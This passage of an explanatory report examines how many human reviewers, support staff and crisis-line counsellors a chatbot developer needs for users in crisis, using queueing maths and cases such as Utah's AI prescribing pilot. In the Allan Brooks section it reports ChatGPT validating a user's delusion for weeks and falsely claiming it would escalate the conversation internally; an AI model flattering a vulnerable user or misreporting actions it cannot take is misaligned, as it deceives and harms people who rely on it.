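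Record-keeping certainly changed, as staff failed to record ethnicity for 39% of patients in the second year but only 4% in the fourth. The patients changed somewhat too, with the share aged 18 to 24 rising from 7% to 14%. The researchers adjusted for age, but not for how long people had waited or for the type of disorder, which was recorded unreliably. They also counted only people who had at least two sessions, so the recovery rates leave out anyone who gave up sooner.

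The other side has stronger evidence. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with 951 patients in four English services. An algorithm recommended low- or high-intensity treatment for patients in the stratified group. About 52% of them had a reliable and clinically significant improvement in depression, compared with 45% under stepped care. Stratified care cost roughly £100 more per patient.

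A randomised trial deserves more weight than a comparison of two years in one service, but the two results may be compatible. In the north-east, clinicians assigned patients by judgement and sent many of them to a long queue. Stratified care probably works best when the assignment is accurate and the intensive treatment has room, and neither is guaranteed in a new AI service.

A developer also can't copy stepped care directly. Patients in the talking-therapies programme fill in a questionnaire at every session, so their therapist can see when the lighter treatment has failed. A chatbot has no such check if a user stops writing. This is a reason to stratify levels 1 and 2, where a failed first step could be fatal, and to use steps only for level 3 and below, asking those users directly a few days later how they are.

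### The staffing sum

Suppose a service has 1 million weekly users and its detector flags 0.22% of them, as in the example in the section on counting rare users. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flagged user, the calculation is:

1,000,000 × 0.22% = 2,200 flagged users a week

2,200 × 20 minutes = 733 hours

733 ÷ 35 hours a week = about 21 reviewers

With 800 million weekly users, the same calculation gives about 16,800 reviewers.

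The result depends heavily on the detector and on how the reviewers work.

| Arrangement, for 1 million users | Flagged users | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 99.9% specificity | 2,200 | 733 | 21 |
| Detector with 99.5% specificity | 6,200 | 2,067 | 59 |
| 99.9% specificity, with a two-minute first look | 2,200 | 473 | 14 |

In the last row, reviewers spend two minutes on every flagged user and another 20 minutes only on the 1,200 who are actually in crisis. This applies the idea of stepped care to reviewers' time and reduces the staff needed by a third. It assumes that reviewers can recognise every false alarm in two minutes, which is optimistic for a long and rambling conversation.

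All three rows are also calculated as if reviewers read conversations for every paid hour. But they need holidays, training and breaks, and probably more breaks than most office workers, given what they read. If they spend 65% of their paid time on cases, the 21 reviewers become 32, and the 16,800 become nearly 26,000.

### Why the average load is not enough

Even if all 21 reviewers could work without a break, people in crisis would wait far too long because flagged users arrive at uneven intervals. Reviewers can't save the spare time from a quiet half hour for when ten users arrive together, so most of those ten have to wait.

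Queueing theory, which began with telephone exchanges, describes this with a quantity called the offered load. It is the average number of staff that the incoming work would keep busy:

offered load = arrivals per hour × hours per case

A service open at all hours with 2,200 flagged users a week averages 13.1 an hour. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 4.37 reviewers around the clock. The 21 reviewers can keep an average of 4.375 people on duty at all times, so those on duty would be busy 99.8% of the time. At that level, the average wait for a review would eventually exceed a day.

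The next table shows the effect of adding a few reviewers. It uses the standard Erlang C formula, which assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times average 20 minutes but vary randomly, and that nobody leaves the queue.

| Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed | Cases that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 70% | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 29 | 38% | 5 minutes |
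| 7 | 34 | 19% | 1.5 minutes |

With five people on each shift, about one case in ten would wait longer than an hour. Adding a sixth would cut the average wait by more than three-quarters. The developer can also handle the most urgent cases first, but the others then wait longer.

Planners often use a short cut called the square-root rule:

staff on duty = offered load + β × √(offered load)

The planner chooses β based on how much waiting is acceptable. With a β of 1, roughly a fifth of cases wait. For an offered load of 4.37, the rule then gives 4.37 + 2.09 = 6.46, which rounds up to seven people.

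For 800 million users, the offered load is about 3,490 and its square root is 59, so the service needs about 3,550 reviewers on duty and 17,000 on the payroll. Spare capacity is 48% of the load in the small service (before rounding) but under 2% in the large one, because random ups and downs largely cancel out over many cases.

The square-root rule covers only chance variation, not a surge with a common cause, such as a faulty update that raises the number of flagged users by 10%. In the small service, the load rises from 4.37 to 4.8, and seven reviewers can still cope. In the large one, it rises to about 3,840, nearly 300 more than the number of reviewers on duty, and the backlog grows by around 20,000 cases a day. A large developer should therefore plan its reserve for the worst surge it thinks plausible and be able to withdraw an update quickly.

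### The review team at OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people review conversations. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation supported by the US nonprofit Pulitzer Center, describes "a tiny group" that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team, which could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The size of this team can't fairly be compared with the 16,800 reviewers in the staffing calculation, because OpenAI never adopted the policy that the calculation assumes.

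A small team has to be very selective. Twenty people, each working 35 hours a week at 20 minutes per case, could review 2,100 cases a week. With 800 million users, that is about one case for every 380,000 users. OpenAI estimated that about one user in 670 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a team of that size, the safeguards would depend almost entirely on the model's replies and on which cases the software puts first.

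### A user who asked for help

Support staff are another part of a developer's capacity, and users in trouble may contact them directly. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. ChatGPT encouraged the belief over about 300 hours of conversation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the chats with Brooks's permission.

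When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. The chatbot replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*), but it had no ability to do so. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claim convincing enough to check with the company (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

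Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. Most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team. Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that nothing in the company's safety process acted on them.

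OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since worked with mental health experts to improve how the chatbot responds to people in distress, by directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions. OpenAI's reply addresses the criticism of the model better than the criticism of the support team.

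One case can't show how often support fails. But Brooks needed someone who could recognise a delusion and knew where to send his case, so hiring more people to send the same replies wouldn't have helped him. Adler recommends staffing support teams properly, using existing safety tools, and nudging users to end long chats and start new ones.

### Loosening review in Utah

A pilot in Utah sets out in advance how human review will decrease. In October 2026, the state let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

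The arrangement puts the most staff time where the system is least proven, and the number of physicians needed no longer grows with every new patient. Even if the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, and 500 cases without a mistake lower that limit only to 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, since most errors would cause a rash or do nothing.

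A chatbot developer that copied these thresholds would learn very little about emergencies. If 0.15% of users are in crisis in a given week, it would need about 330,000 users before it could review 500 people in crisis. It should therefore count cases at each level of urgency separately, and loosen review of level 4 long before level 2. It could also make each step depend on the error rate that reviewers find, and go back a step after a major update.

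### Beds without nurses

When planners add the kind of capacity that is quickest to build, much of it can go unused, as happened with England's Nightingale hospitals. In spring 2020, the NHS expected COVID-19 to overwhelm its intensive care units, so it converted exhibition centres and other large buildings into temporary hospitals. The first, in London, took nine days to prepare and had space for up to 4,000 beds, but it treated only 54 patients in the first wave.

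Low demand was part of the reason, because existing hospitals had greatly expanded their own intensive care. But the Guardian reported in April 2020 that the London hospital had also turned away about 50 patients, some 30 of them because it lacked staff. An intensive care patient normally has a dedicated nurse, and the nurses with the right training already worked in the hospitals that wanted to send the patients. Even a plan for each specialist nurse to supervise the care of six patients, with help from less specialised staff, needed far more specialist nurses than London could spare.

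Defenders of the programme see the hospitals as insurance, and there was good reason to prepare for the worst. Nobody knew in March 2020 how bad the epidemic would become, and an empty emergency hospital is a better outcome than a full one. But if the worst had happened, the hospitals would have provided much less care than their 4,000 beds suggested, because a hospital can treat only as many patients as its scarcest resource allows.

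Engineers can build detectors and dashboards in weeks, but these tools may produce thousands of flags that nobody is qualified to assess. Existing staff may also have the wrong skills. Khaleej Times reports that OpenAI once had an investigations team that looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. A fraud expert may not be able to tell a manic episode from a burst of enthusiasm. Before adding a detector, a developer should work out who will handle what it finds and how long those people will take to train.

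### Whether crisis lines can absorb the referrals

Referring users to a crisis line moves the work to another organisation, which needs enough staff to do it. In the United States, the main crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of local centres that people can call, text or message online. It had received about 16.5 million contacts by mid-2025, three years after its launch, according to the health policy organisation KFF. That averages roughly 106,000 a week, and recent weeks will have been busier because use of the line has grown.

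OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million users a week worldwide show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a fifth of them are in the United States, that is 240,000 people a week. The effect on 988 depends on how many of them would call only because of a referral.

| Share who contact 988 because of a referral | Extra contacts a week | Increase over the three-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 2% |
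| 10% | 24,000 | 23% |
| 25% | 60,000 | 57% |

The network could probably absorb the first of these easily. The second would need about 230 more counsellors, if each contact takes 20 minutes and counsellors work 35 hours a week without a break. Counsellors would also need spare capacity, as reviewers do, and small local centres would need proportionally more than a single national one.

Nobody appears to have published the share of users who follow a chatbot's referral, so it isn't clear which row is most accurate. The developer is in the best position to find out. It could ask users the next day whether they got through and whether it helped, and share the totals with the crisis lines. If a product change is likely to increase referrals sharply, the developer should warn the lines beforehand and arguably help pay for the extra staff. It also needs to check each country's lines separately,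 since those in some countries may go unanswered at night.

More referrals aren't always better. A model that gives a crisis number to everyone who mentions a bad day will send the crisis line some people who only wanted to talk, and their calls may delay an answer for someone in danger.

### Privacy and false alarms

Staff can judge context that a detector misses, but to do so they have to read things the user may never have told anyone else. Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, and she might have told it nothing if she had expected a stranger to read her words.

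*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people already read some ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. This weakens the claim that users now have perfect privacy and that safety review would end it. Safety review could still harm users, because a safety reviewer may act on what a particular person wrote, for instance by alerting someone.

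OpenAI has said that it plans to encrypt messages so that even the company can't read them, and to detect safety problems with fully automated systems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". These aims are hard to combine because an automated system would have to decide which conversations to open to the reviewers, and each one it opened by mistake would breach someone's privacy as well as waste the reviewers' time.

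Human review can also protect users from the detector's mistakes. In the service with 1 million users, the detector flags 1,200 people in crisis and about 1,000 who are not. If it alerted a relative every time, 45% of the alerts would be wrong. If reviewers read each case first and judge 90% correctly in each group, they approve 1,080 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones, so the share of wrong alerts falls to about 8%. However, they also miss 120 people in crisis whom the detector had found, and they read the conversations of about 1,000 people who were never in crisis.

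At 800 million users, even this arrangement would produce 80,000 wrong alerts a week. A mistaken call to a violent partner, or a police visit to someone who is frightened of the police, could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The developer should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. It can show a helpline number on weak evidence. Before contacting anyone else, it should normally ask the user directly and have a trained person read the relevant part of the conversation, and the person it contacts should normally be someone the user chose in advance.

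OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged in October 2026 that even specialists disagree about how to handle such crises. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, rejected that answer, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. With a family's consent, researchers could look for the point where a referral, an alert or a reviewer might have made a difference. They would also need conversations from people who survived similar crises, because a warning sign that precedes every death may precede recovery just as often.
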